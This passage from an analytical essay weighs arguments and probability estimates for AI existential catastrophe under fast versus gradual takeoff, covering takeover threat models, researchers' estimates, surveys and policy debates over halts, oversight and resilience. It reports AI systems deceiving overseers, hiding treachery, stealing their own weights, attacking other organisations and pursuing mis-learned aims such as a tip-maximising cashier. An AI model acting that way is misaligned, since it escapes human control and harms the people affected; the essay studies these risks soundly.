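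The reply therefore uses superintelligence to explain why AI's victory lasts, but not how AI wins. It also requires the AIs to hold on to power until superintelligence exists. If people have a 2% chance of regaining control each year, the AIs have an 82% chance of holding on for ten years and a 36% chance of holding on for fifty. If people's chance is 10% a year, those figures fall to 35% and 0.5%. This requirement weakens the reply only a little for someone who thinks superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a few years, but a great deal for someone who expects it to take a century. Anyone who believes superintelligence is impossible can't use the reply, and has to show that AI could keep power indefinitely without it.

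### Extinction, a stable regime and slow loss

It is easier to destroy something permanently than to preserve something permanently. Between 1209 and 1229 the Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill gives this as an example of an ideology becoming entrenched. The Cathars never came back, but less than two centuries later the Catholic Church lost control over much of the continent in the Reformation.

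Human extinction, like the destruction of the Cathars, would need nobody to maintain it once it had happened, and it would be permanent even if the AIs broke down a week later. The only difficulty is causing it. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too, so an AI that wanted to survive would first have to become self-sufficient. That requirement doesn't restrain an AI whose goal doesn't depend on its own survival, or AIs that kill people as a side effect of fighting one another.

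A war that left survivors might instead end in collapse. The AIs would then lose their power supply along with everyone else, so no AI could stop the survivors from rebuilding. The collapse would be permanent only if something else stopped them. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives the example of a catastrophe that also ruins the environment.

MacAskill questions whether human extinction would leave the future without civilization. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilization at more than 50%. If no species did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that it stays empty. On these estimates, if the other civilizations were as good as ours on average, the expected loss from extinction would be about a quarter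 of what it would be if nothing could replace us. These are guesses about hundreds of millions of years, and extinction would still be permanent for humanity.

Like the medieval Church, a regime that AI enforces has to keep defeating challengers to survive. It needs loyal AI copies, enough robots or obedient workers to run its machines, and either no serious rivals or a lasting balance of power with them. It also has to survive every new technology until there are none left to invent. If AI never exceeds human level, such a regime might last much longer than any in history, but the case that it would last forever is weak. That case becomes much stronger if the regime lasts long enough to build more capable AI.

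People may gradually lose influence without anyone trying to keep them out of power. Competition keeps them out, because any country that puts people back in charge falls behind. But competition is also one of the main causes of change, and people might recover their influence if the pressure eased or rival countries agreed to act together. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented that recovery, such as people forgetting how to do the work or AIs gaining the legal right to refuse to hand power back.

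MacAskill describes two other ways the loss could become permanent. Most future beings will probably be AIs whose designers choose what they value, so the habits of a period in which people had little influence could pass unchanged to everyone who came after. Groups that settled other star systems might also be able to defend them indefinitely, which would make the distribution of power at the time of settlement very hard to change. AI at about human level may be enough to design AIs that keep their values, but it is probably not enough to settle other star systems, so a slow loss that depended on settlement would stay reversible while AI remained at that level.

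## How probability estimates change without fast takeoff

If AI could cause a permanent catastrophe after years of gradual progress, disproving fast takeoff would lower the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. People disagree widely about how far it would fall. Some consider takeoff speed one of the most important open questions about AI, while others think it makes little difference.

### Splitting the risk by takeoff speed

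Let f be the chance of a fast takeoff, a the chance of an existential catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and b the chance if it isn't. The overall probability P is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each kind of takeoff is:

P = f × a + (1 − f) × b

The table applies this to two illustrative cases with invented numbers.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast takeoff (f) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
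| Risk if takeoff is fast (a) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Risk if takeoff isn't fast (b) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Overall risk (P) | 0.125 | 0.925 |
| Overall risk after ruling out fast takeoff | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Someone with the numbers in Case 1 thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely but would probably be deadly, and that gradual progress is fairly safe. Their overall risk estimate is 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125, and it falls by more than half if they rule out fast takeoff. Someone with the numbers in Case 2 thinks a fast takeoff is five times as likely, yet ruling it out barely changes their estimate. The estimate always falls by f × (a − b), which is small if fast takeoff was already very unlikely or if gradual progress is nearly as dangerous. The remaining risk is b, the risk under gradual progress, so someone who is still worried after ruling out fast takeoff must think b is high.

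In Case 2, ruling out fast takeoff lowers the risk only slightly, even though fast takeoffs account for about half of it (0.475 of 0.925). The probability assigned to fast takeoff moves to gradual takeoff, which is almost as dangerous.

When Yudkowsky said that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff, he was claiming a high b. Collier replied that nobody had shown b to be anywhere near 1.

In the formula, b is an average over takeoffs that last two years and takeoffs that last fifty. Suppose the 0.05 in Case 1 is the average of a 0.09 risk if takeoff lasts a few years and a 0.01 risk if it lasts decades, with the two equally likely. Evidence that takeoff will last about three years would then rule out fast takeoff but lower the overall risk only from 0.125 to 0.09.

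The change in someone's probability estimates also depends on how they learn that takeoff will be gradual. They would learn little else from a proof that chips can't be made fast enough, but if they watched AI improve gradually for ten years, they would also see how well people deal with its faults, so b would change as well.

A shift like the one in Case 1 may have happened among people who prioritise AI risk. Garfinkel was "pretty confident" in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that over the previous three years their belief in discontinuous progress had weakened and there was "less of a doom-y vibe". Other views had changed at the same time, including how soon people expected very advanced AI, so we can't tell how much of the change in mood was due to changed views about takeoff.

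### Two researchers who discussed both kinds of takeoff

Rohin Shah has come closest to giving all three numbers. In 2019 he told AI Impacts he was about 90% confident that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, and he named gradual takeoff as his biggest reason. If AI instead went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week, he estimated "70% of doom or something, maybe more". He trusted this figure even less than his others because he couldn't picture such a world.

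Shah gave another estimate in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, an April 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast with Buck Shlegeris. Asked for the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe "unconditional on anything", he said 5%. A few minutes later he explained that he kept forgetting to mention that this assumed a gradual takeoff, so the 5% is a conditional estimate (b), not an overall one (P).

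His figure for fast takeoff is less clear. When the host suggested 10%, Shah agreed, but then said he was "pretty pessimistic" about fast takeoff, which fits 70% much better. In a later online comment, he recalled saying something like 80% on the podcast. But in the podcast's discussion of probabilities, he used 80% only as a chance of gradual takeoff, so he may have been partly recalling the 2019 interview.

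Shah's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff depends on when very advanced AI arrives. If it arrives within a couple of decades, he thinks gradual takeoff is 95% likely. If it takes three to five decades, he lowers this to 80%, because there would be more time for somebody to discover a completely different way of building AI. The next table combines these figures with his 5% chance of catastrophe under gradual takeoff and a chance of either 70% or 80% under fast takeoff.

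| When very advanced AI arrives | Chance of fast takeoff | Overall risk if a is 70% | Overall risk if a is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 20 years | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| In 30 to 50 years | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Fast takeoff ruled out | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Shah didn't do this calculation, and the inputs come from conversations months apart. His 2019 estimate also covered a narrower outcome and assumed no extra work by people who worry about the long-term future, while the 5% figure assumed such work. Still, the table shows that even a 5% chance of fast takeoff can increase a small risk by more than half.

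Shah uses "fast takeoff" to mean a discontinuity. He stresses that a gradual takeoff could still happen quickly, so his 5% covers some futures in which AI transforms the world within a few years. He also says that he is reporting only his own model, and that spending five hours with someone from MIRI would probably raise his estimate of the chance of a discontinuity.

Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI at the time, gave a 50% chance of existential catastrophe and a 70% chance of gradual takeoff. He did not consider takeoff speed a very important source of his disagreement with Shah. He put the chance of having good alignment methods by the time they mattered at about 30%, where "good" meant that anyone who wanted an aligned system could build one without falling behind. Without such methods, he expected fast takeoff to go very badly and thought gradual takeoff also had a very high probability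 of doom.

If we read this as a 70% risk under fast takeoff, the chance that good methods are missing, his overall 50% implies a risk of about 41% under gradual takeoff, since 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.41 is about 0.5. Ruling out fast takeoff would lower his estimate from 50% to 41%, still far above Shah's total. He and Shah differ mainly over b, the risk under gradual takeoff.

### Working back from a single number

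Most people give only an overall probability, but this can still say something about b if we also know how likely they think fast takeoff is. Fast takeoff can't contribute more than f to the total, even if it always ends in catastrophe. Gradual takeoff has to account for the rest:

b ≥ (P − f) / (1 − f)

For Shlegeris, this gives at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7, or 29%, however likely he thinks catastrophe would be in a fast takeoff. If P is smaller than f, the formula sets no minimum.

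Paul Christiano's estimates, collected in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, are not conditional on takeoff speed. He puts the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, including 9% from causes other than takeover, such as a more destructive war. His broadest estimate is a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for those other deaths, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

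In the comment mentioned earlier that appears to be his, Christiano gives a truly abrupt leap less than a 10% chance. If fast takeoff means such a leap, his estimates imply that without one, the risk of takeover is at least (0.22 − 0.1)/0.9, or 13%, and the risk of irreversibly messing up the future is at least 40%. But the same comment gives a 40 to 50% chance of fast takeoff as his essay defines it, by how quickly the economy grows. Under that definition, his 22% estimate sets no minimum for the risk of takeover without fast takeoff. Any claim about how much someone's estimate depends on fast takeoff therefore needs a definition of "fast".

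Christiano used to be less worried relative to his peers. In 2019, he was more optimistic than researchers at MIRI, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thought it unlikely in advance that any particular problem would reduce the expected value of the future by 10%. He also believed there were several "saving throws", or further chances for things to turn out well after something goes wrong. Gradual progress should leave more of these chances.

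Joe Carlsmith's 5% is the best-known estimate that doesn't start from fast takeoff. In his 2021 report he gave each of the six claims about power-seeking AI a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning, strategically aware AI at reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
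| Aligned versions are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is not his value of b. He only declined to assume a fast takeoff, so the estimate covers takeoffs of every speed. Speed probably matters most to the fifth claim, because it affects whether people can stop misaligned systems from gaining more power. If a fast takeoff raised that claim's probability from 40% to 90% and changed nothing else, the total would be about 12%. If a gradual takeoff lowered it to 20%, the total would be under 3%.

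Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought b was much lower. He argued that catastrophe needs either a sudden explosion in AI ability or many AI systems that deceive people in the same way for years. Otherwise, he expected competition to restrain misaligned AI as it restrains other dangerous agents. His example was China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but can't take over the world because others oppose it. He also thought governments could stop a hostile AI by blocking chip shipments or bombing its data centres.

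Carlsmith replied that his main concern does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI, since misaligned systems could restrain one another and still take power from people. He doubted that controlling chips would help much after training, because a trained system may need only a small share of the world's computing power to be a serious threat. The disagreement over b is about whether people would stay competitive using the AI tools they can control. Aschenbrenner largely assumes they would, while Carlsmith thinks any advantages people have without aligned AI would probably be temporary.

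### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied, and they published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of several ways. The options included a takeover by one superintelligence, Christiano's two gradual stories, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

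This survey therefore measured the share of the risk from each path, the quantity that misleads people in Case 2. To turn a share into b, we also need the probability of fast takeoff and the overall risk. Suppose a respondent thinks a quarter of the risk comes from fast takeoff, gives fast takeoff a 10% chance and puts the overall risk at 20%. Then b is 0.75 × 0.2/0.9, or about 17%. The survey's scenario of a single superintelligence is also only a rough match for fast takeoff, since one system could win more slowly.

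AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of machine learning researchers about the overall risk. Its surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 drew 352, 738 and 2,778 responses. In each survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% when the cause in the question was "future AI advances", and 10% when it was humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but a difference this large shows how much wording affects estimates of low probabilities.

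The same surveys asked how soon AI would become vastly better than humans after matching them. In 2022 the median answer was a 10% chance within two years. Someone who held both medians, a 5% overall risk and a 10% chance of fast takeoff, could consistently put b anywhere from zero (if all the risk comes from fast takeoff) to 5.6% (if none of it does).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. These estimates therefore leave out much of what people fear from gradual progress, such as a slow but permanent loss of human influence that leaves people alive.

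In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement for weeks. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, both close to where they had started. But the sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. This category was broader than existential catastrophe and included large falls in human wellbeing. Sceptics who think a disaster this century is very unlikely may therefore still think that slow change could end badly.

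None of these surveys included separate questions about the risk given a fast takeoff and the risk given a gradual one. We therefore know roughly how worried several groups are, but not how worried they would be if they ruled out fast takeoff, which a survey could measure with one extra question.

### Whether a slower takeoff is safer

In all the estimates above, a is at least as high as b. The main reason to expect this is that gradual progress lets people see AI fail while the failures are still survivable. Shah gives the example of an AI restaurant cashier. A customer discovers that the cashier gives him a free meal if he mentions a painful breakup. Others copy him, and the company loses millions of dollars before switching the system off. Months later, engineers find that the cashier had learned in training to value tips a hundred times as much as payments, and that people who felt guilty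 about the free food had been leaving big tips. Researchers everywhere learn from this that a capable system can pursue the wrong aim.

One commenter discussing the example with Shah had trouble imagining the warnings that would matter most, because an AI might be either clever enough to hide its treachery until too late or too simple to be treacherous at all. The commenter also thought months was a long time for an investigation, even in a slow takeoff. Shah answered that the cashier case would come early, before the world had sped up much. Carlsmith makes a related point about larger accidents in his reply to Aschenbrenner. There may be few AIs dangerous enough to frighten the whole world into stopping but not dangerous enough to win.

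Shah also values testing safety techniques on real systems as they grow more capable. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shlegeris asked how much such tests would prove. He compared three levels of AI capability: a dog, a human and a thousand John von Neumanns. Some ways of controlling dogs don't work on people, and a technique for a problem that appears only in superhuman systems can't be tested on weaker ones. He still thought the tests would help somewhat.

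Even when researchers can see a fault, it may be hard to remove. Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Wiblin in 2026 that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once. A change meant to improve one, such as safety, can unexpectedly affect others. Extra months are very valuable for this work, but only if companies use them for it.

There are also reasons to think a slow takeoff could be more dangerous. The outcome of a fast takeoff may depend on one project, while a slow one gives many companies and governments time to build dangerous systems. More projects make a disaster that needs only one misaligned system more likely, although other systems may be able to contain the misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, companies also race again with every new model instead of once, and AI has time to cause unemployment and political unrest before the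 most dangerous systems arrive. Governments might then have less attention and public trust for dealing with those systems.

People may also become too confident that AI is safe. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider before switching it on. In both cases there was an obvious moment to stop and check. If AI improves a little every few months, there may be no such moment, and each release that does no serious harm makes calls for caution look more alarmist.

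Believing that progress will be gradual can make a fast takeoff more dangerous. The commenter who questioned the cashier example imagined a company that has built a system far larger than any before it. Critics warn that the system may already be deceptive and able to take over. The company replies that discontinuities are rare and nothing terrible has happened yet, so any fault will show up as a harmless warning, and it releases the system. Shah thought this scenario quite likely, though he expected the company to appeal to past trends in AI ability rather than to slow takeoff. He said he would probably make similar arguments himself. If the company is wrong, it will have skipped precautions that might have helped because it was confident. In the formula, a widespread belief that f is low could therefore raise a.

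Some people have argued for developing AI sooner to make takeoff slower. Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AI to arrive soon and take off slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this without fully accepting it. The main concern is overhang, meaning chips and other resources that developers could use but haven't yet. If companies hold back while chips keep improving, the next large training run could produce a sudden jump. The essay also argues that a month is more useful during takeoff than before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems and use each generation to help align the next.

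One reader of the essay guessed, without measurements, that a six-month pause now would leave about three fewer months during takeoff, because chips would keep improving while algorithms did not. If so, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader, also without measurements, thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as a month now, in which case the pause would lose five times as much useful time as it gained.

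A further comment on the essay compares two possible worlds. In one, the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhang matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, speeding up gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the invented jump from 5% to 50%. If speeding up instead lowered the chance of survival in the second world, perhaps because companies used the time to race, holding back would give the better odds. The commenter also pointed out that companies can't just choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

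## Which strong conclusions survive the weaker premises

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% are both worried about AI, but they don't have reason to support the same policies. Writers often draw four conclusions from the argument for catastrophe:

- Catastrophe is nearly certain if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods.
- Only a worldwide halt would help.
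- Reducing the risk deserves very high priority.
- Companies should develop AI more slowly, or governments should watch them more closely.

People tend to accept or reject these as a package, but each one needs different premises.

### Whether catastrophe is nearly certain

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris expresses a good deal of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. The book's title makes the broader claim without either condition. To justify it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume either that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, or that the differences won't matter.

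A fast takeoff that began soon would leave the world little time to change. If progress is gradual, researchers will get years of practice with powerful AI and will see it do harm that nobody intended. The case that catastrophe is nearly certain then has to show that none of this would help. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares believe it wouldn't help but say almost nothing in their book to support that view, and he disagrees with them.

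In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds similar gaps. He reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers this estimate premature because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

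On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on comparisons with other kinds of engineering. Their online supplement accepts that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but adds that nuclear weapons, unlike superintelligence, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while superintelligence is so far developing from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also thinks near-future AI might be able to help with alignment research and still be safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people couldn't tell which of the AI's proposed solutions were right. That is a real difficulty, but some proposals could still be useful because researchers can test them on weaker systems.

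On whether the AI would win, Kraus points out that people could have made Sable's task harder at every obstacle it gets past in the book's story. They could have guarded its files better, tightened security at biology laboratories, or used cheap language models to read everything it wrote.

He also finds the world around Sable implausible. Its makers do no real safety testing on a system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Events in 2026 partly support both sides, since OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face but had another incident soon after it resumed.

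Another common objection is that a story with many steps must be improbable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised it against the book, and Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI would try several approaches and keep others in reserve, so one failure wouldn't save anybody. This is a good answer. A plan with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only 33% of the time, but an AI with eight such independent plans would have about a 96% chance that at least one succeeds.

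However, every plan depends on the AI being misaligned. If the chance of that is 70%, eight plans give a 67% chance of catastrophe, and more plans could not raise it above 70%. Mowshowitz, who recommends the book, agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident.

The strength of a conclusion also depends on confidence in the argument for it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on assessing rare disasters, explains that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 99% if an argument is sound and 20% if it isn't. To reach an overall estimate of 95%, they would have to be about 95% sure that the argument is sound. Few people could be that sure of an argument that depends on so many disputed claims.

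The same correction raises very low estimates. If an argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 10%, the overall risk is about 1.1%, eleven times the original estimate.

### What a 5% risk can justify

Showing that catastrophe is not nearly certain leaves most of the practical case for reducing the risk intact. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI would discover moral truths and obey them. Someone unsure whether it would should lower their estimate of the risk, but not to zero, so the paper concludes that AI still poses an existential risk. The conclusion is correct but weak, because almost anything has some chance of ending in disaster. To decide how much effort the risk deserves, we need a rule that accounts for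 its size and what people can do about it.

The usual rule is that a measure is worth taking if

fall in probability × loss > cost

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, about 8.3 billion people, and a research programme would lower the chance to 4.9%. The programme would prevent 0.001 × 8.3 billion, or 8.3 million, expected deaths. Even if we value each life at only $100,000, far less than governments in rich countries normally do, the programme is worth up to $830 billion. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and also thinks the programme would remove a fiftieth of it, the programme is worth up to about $17 billion. A 5% risk can therefore justify a very high priority without fast takeoff, a single dominant AI or near-certain doom.

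The rule depends on how much an action lowers the probability, not on the probability itself. Spending money on a 5% risk would be pointless if nothing could reduce it. A small risk that people can easily reduce may deserve more effort than a large one that they can't.

We also have to count any benefits that people give up. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses the safety of a particle collider, argues that no risk is worth taking unless it brings some benefit. The world loses little if a physics experiment is delayed, but delaying AI could also delay medical treatments. A research programme that doesn't slow AI down avoids most of this loss.

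Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future, might leave everyone alive and even fairly prosperous. The loss is then harder to measure, and an estimate based on deaths would miss most of it. People who give such outcomes very high priority usually appeal to the long-term future. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that recent defences of longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future, rely on the astronomical number of people who might live in it. If a trillion people might live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to outweigh almost anything else.

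David Thorstad has challenged this arithmetic in his work on longtermism, partly because surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity survives four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely raises the average to five. If the risk is 1%, removing it for this century raises the average from 99 to 100. In both cases the gain is one century, which is valuable but not astronomical.

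Lowering this century's risk has astronomical value only if the risk falls sharply afterward and stays low. If it falls to 0.1% per century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds ten centuries to humanity's expected survival time, compared with only five years if the risk stays at 20%. People who expect such a fall often expect aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers. An argument without superintelligence therefore needs another reason to think that later centuries will be much safer.

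Thorstad's objection matters less when billions of living people might die, since the calculation for the research programme did not count future people. It is a bigger problem for the claim that slow disempowerment deserves priority over nearly everything else.

Scott Alexander raises a more practical worry in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. People have warned that falling sperm counts, dying insects or a sudden shift in the climate could be disastrous, and it is hard to be more than 90% sure that any one of these warnings is wrong. If we changed everything in response to each one, we would often do great damage for nothing. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilize millions of people by force. But ignoring speculative warnings left countries unprepared when COVID-19 spread beyond China. Alexander doesn't think a simple rule can settle which warnings deserve a response, but he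 finds AI more worrying than most of the others, partly because it may be impossible to react once a superintelligence exists.

His examples are a good reason to distrust a 5% estimate based on little more than a failure to rule something out, but a weaker reason to reject research and testing, which do little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

### Whether only a halt would help

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which leading countries would ban further progress in AI. As Alexander summarizes it, an agency would inspect any large collection of AI chips, people without a licence could own only a few, and research on making AI training more efficient would be illegal. If a country built a forbidden data centre, the others would bomb it as a last resort, even at the risk of nuclear war. Alexander expects they would want the ban to last for decades. He says the Machine Intelligence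 Research Institute regards ordinary safety measures as nearly useless against the danger.

Will MacAskill criticized the proposed treaty in 2025. He thought it was extremely unlikely to happen and could do harm if countries implemented it badly, for instance by stopping the leading companies while others caught up. He also thought it distracted people from technical and political measures they could take now.

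Rob Bensinger, who works at the institute, read MacAskill as willing to let companies race to superintelligence. He replied that for this to go well, alignment would have to be fairly easy, AI progress would have to stay gradual, and both careful and careless companies would have to avoid serious mistakes. He thought it hard to be more than 90% confident that all three conditions would hold, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. He compared taking that risk to putting your family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

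MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, and he expected AI to speed up its own development enormously. He called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving a range of 1% to 40%, and said he had put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He favoured many measures that would each help a little, including research, regulation and ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He also said that the book's argument isn't for a 10% chance of ruin. He thought someone could consistently believe that the risk was 10% and that only a worldwide halt would reduce it, but he didn't know anyone who did.

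The table shows why the size of the risk doesn't settle whether other measures would help. All the numbers are invented.

| | Risk if nobody acts | Risk with many partial measures | Risk with a halt | What a halt adds to the partial measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, partial measures work | 5% | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Low risk, partial measures fail | 5% | 4.9% | 1% | 3.9 points |
| High risk, partial measures work | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
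| High risk, partial measures fail | 95% | 94% | 10% | 84 points |

If partial measures fail, only a halt would help much, whether the risk starts at 5% or 95%. If partial measures lower the risk from 50% to 15%, they help too, but a halt would still lower it by another ten percentage points and might well be worth its downsides.

Bensinger's plane analogy is a good argument against the race he thought MacAskill was defending. It doesn't show that only a halt would help, because a passenger could also have the plane repaired. Bensinger adds that someone fleeing a war zone might have to take the plane, but would look desperately for a better one.

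So the claim that only a halt would help needs the separate premise that the other measures would achieve almost nothing. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, argues that an AI too weak to notice that its aims conflict with ours is probably too weak to solve alignment, while an AI able to solve it would probably mislead us. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that AI help, extra time and deals with misaligned systems would all be insufficient.

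One reader asked instead why anybody should be confident that these measures *would* be sufficient. But MacAskill can reject the claim that only a halt would help by showing that the measures would lower the probability of catastrophe. He would need much more confidence in them to show that nobody should want a halt as well.

Fast takeoff leaves little time to use partial measures, and superintelligence makes it easier for AI to defeat them, so both support the premise that such measures fail. Without those assumptions, partial measures have a better chance. Bensinger denies that a slower takeoff helps much, comparing it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He would have to show that a slower takeoff would still almost always end in catastrophe.

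Competition supports part of the premise, since some measures would work only if governments imposed them on everyone. But governments could require every company to test its systems, or limit the speed of development, without stopping it.

Mowshowitz thinks that what to demand depends on this premise too. He says that people who believe smaller measures matter very little should ask for the halt, however unpopular it is, while people who believe smaller measures can help, as he does, should campaign for those. MacAskill sees a drawback in making the halt the public face of AI safety. He describes trying to persuade a potential donor who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. He failed because the potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and considered that foolish.

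### Slower development or closer watch

Shlegeris agreed with MacAskill about what the book had and hadn't shown, but he also told Bensinger that much weaker claims matter most for deciding what to do. Bensinger agreed that he had probably misjudged MacAskill. He said his side cared far more about whether people accept the need for government involvement, chip monitoring and the option of slowing down than about whether they put the risk at 20% to 50% or much higher.

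The case for monitoring AI more closely needs the weakest premises. LawAI, a research organisation on AI law, argues for giving governments the ability to respond to many possible futures. It assumes that there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that what such AI will be able to do is very uncertain, and that some government oversight will eventually be needed. None of these assumptions requires AI to be misaligned. If the danger turns out to be small, inspectors and reporting rules will have been something of a burden, but governments can abolish them.

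Slowing down AI development has greater downsides, and whether it helps depends more on timing. MacAskill wants to slow an intelligence explosion, but he leans slightly towards speeding up AI development now, partly because of the overhang argument that an earlier takeoff would be slower. He says he often changes his mind about this. So someone can accept a substantial risk of takeover and still oppose a slowdown now.

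The most direct opposition comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, even if AI methods improve quickly. They also expect people to keep control of it through audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs.

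They also expect regulation to stop most races to the bottom, as it did in food production and aviation. They point out that in self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, and doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 preprint in which AI was far better than canvassers at raising donations doesn't refute this, since people often give to charity willingly. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast describes the median outcome, and that they haven't tried to estimate probabilities. A person could accept their forecast as the most likely future and still think there is a 5% chance of something far worse.

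They reply that extreme precautions could do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call a policy extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs. They doubt that restricting access to powerful models would gain more than a few months before others caught up. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, for example by improving security at hospitals and power companies and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

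This is a strong case against trying to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, which is its main subject. It is a weaker case against slowing frontier companies, because a few extra months could let researchers find a fault before anyone builds a more powerful system. Resilience would also help in the takeover scenarios, since better computer security would make it harder for an AI to steal its own files or break into other systems. People who disagree about the probability of takeover can therefore agree on much of the resilience work.

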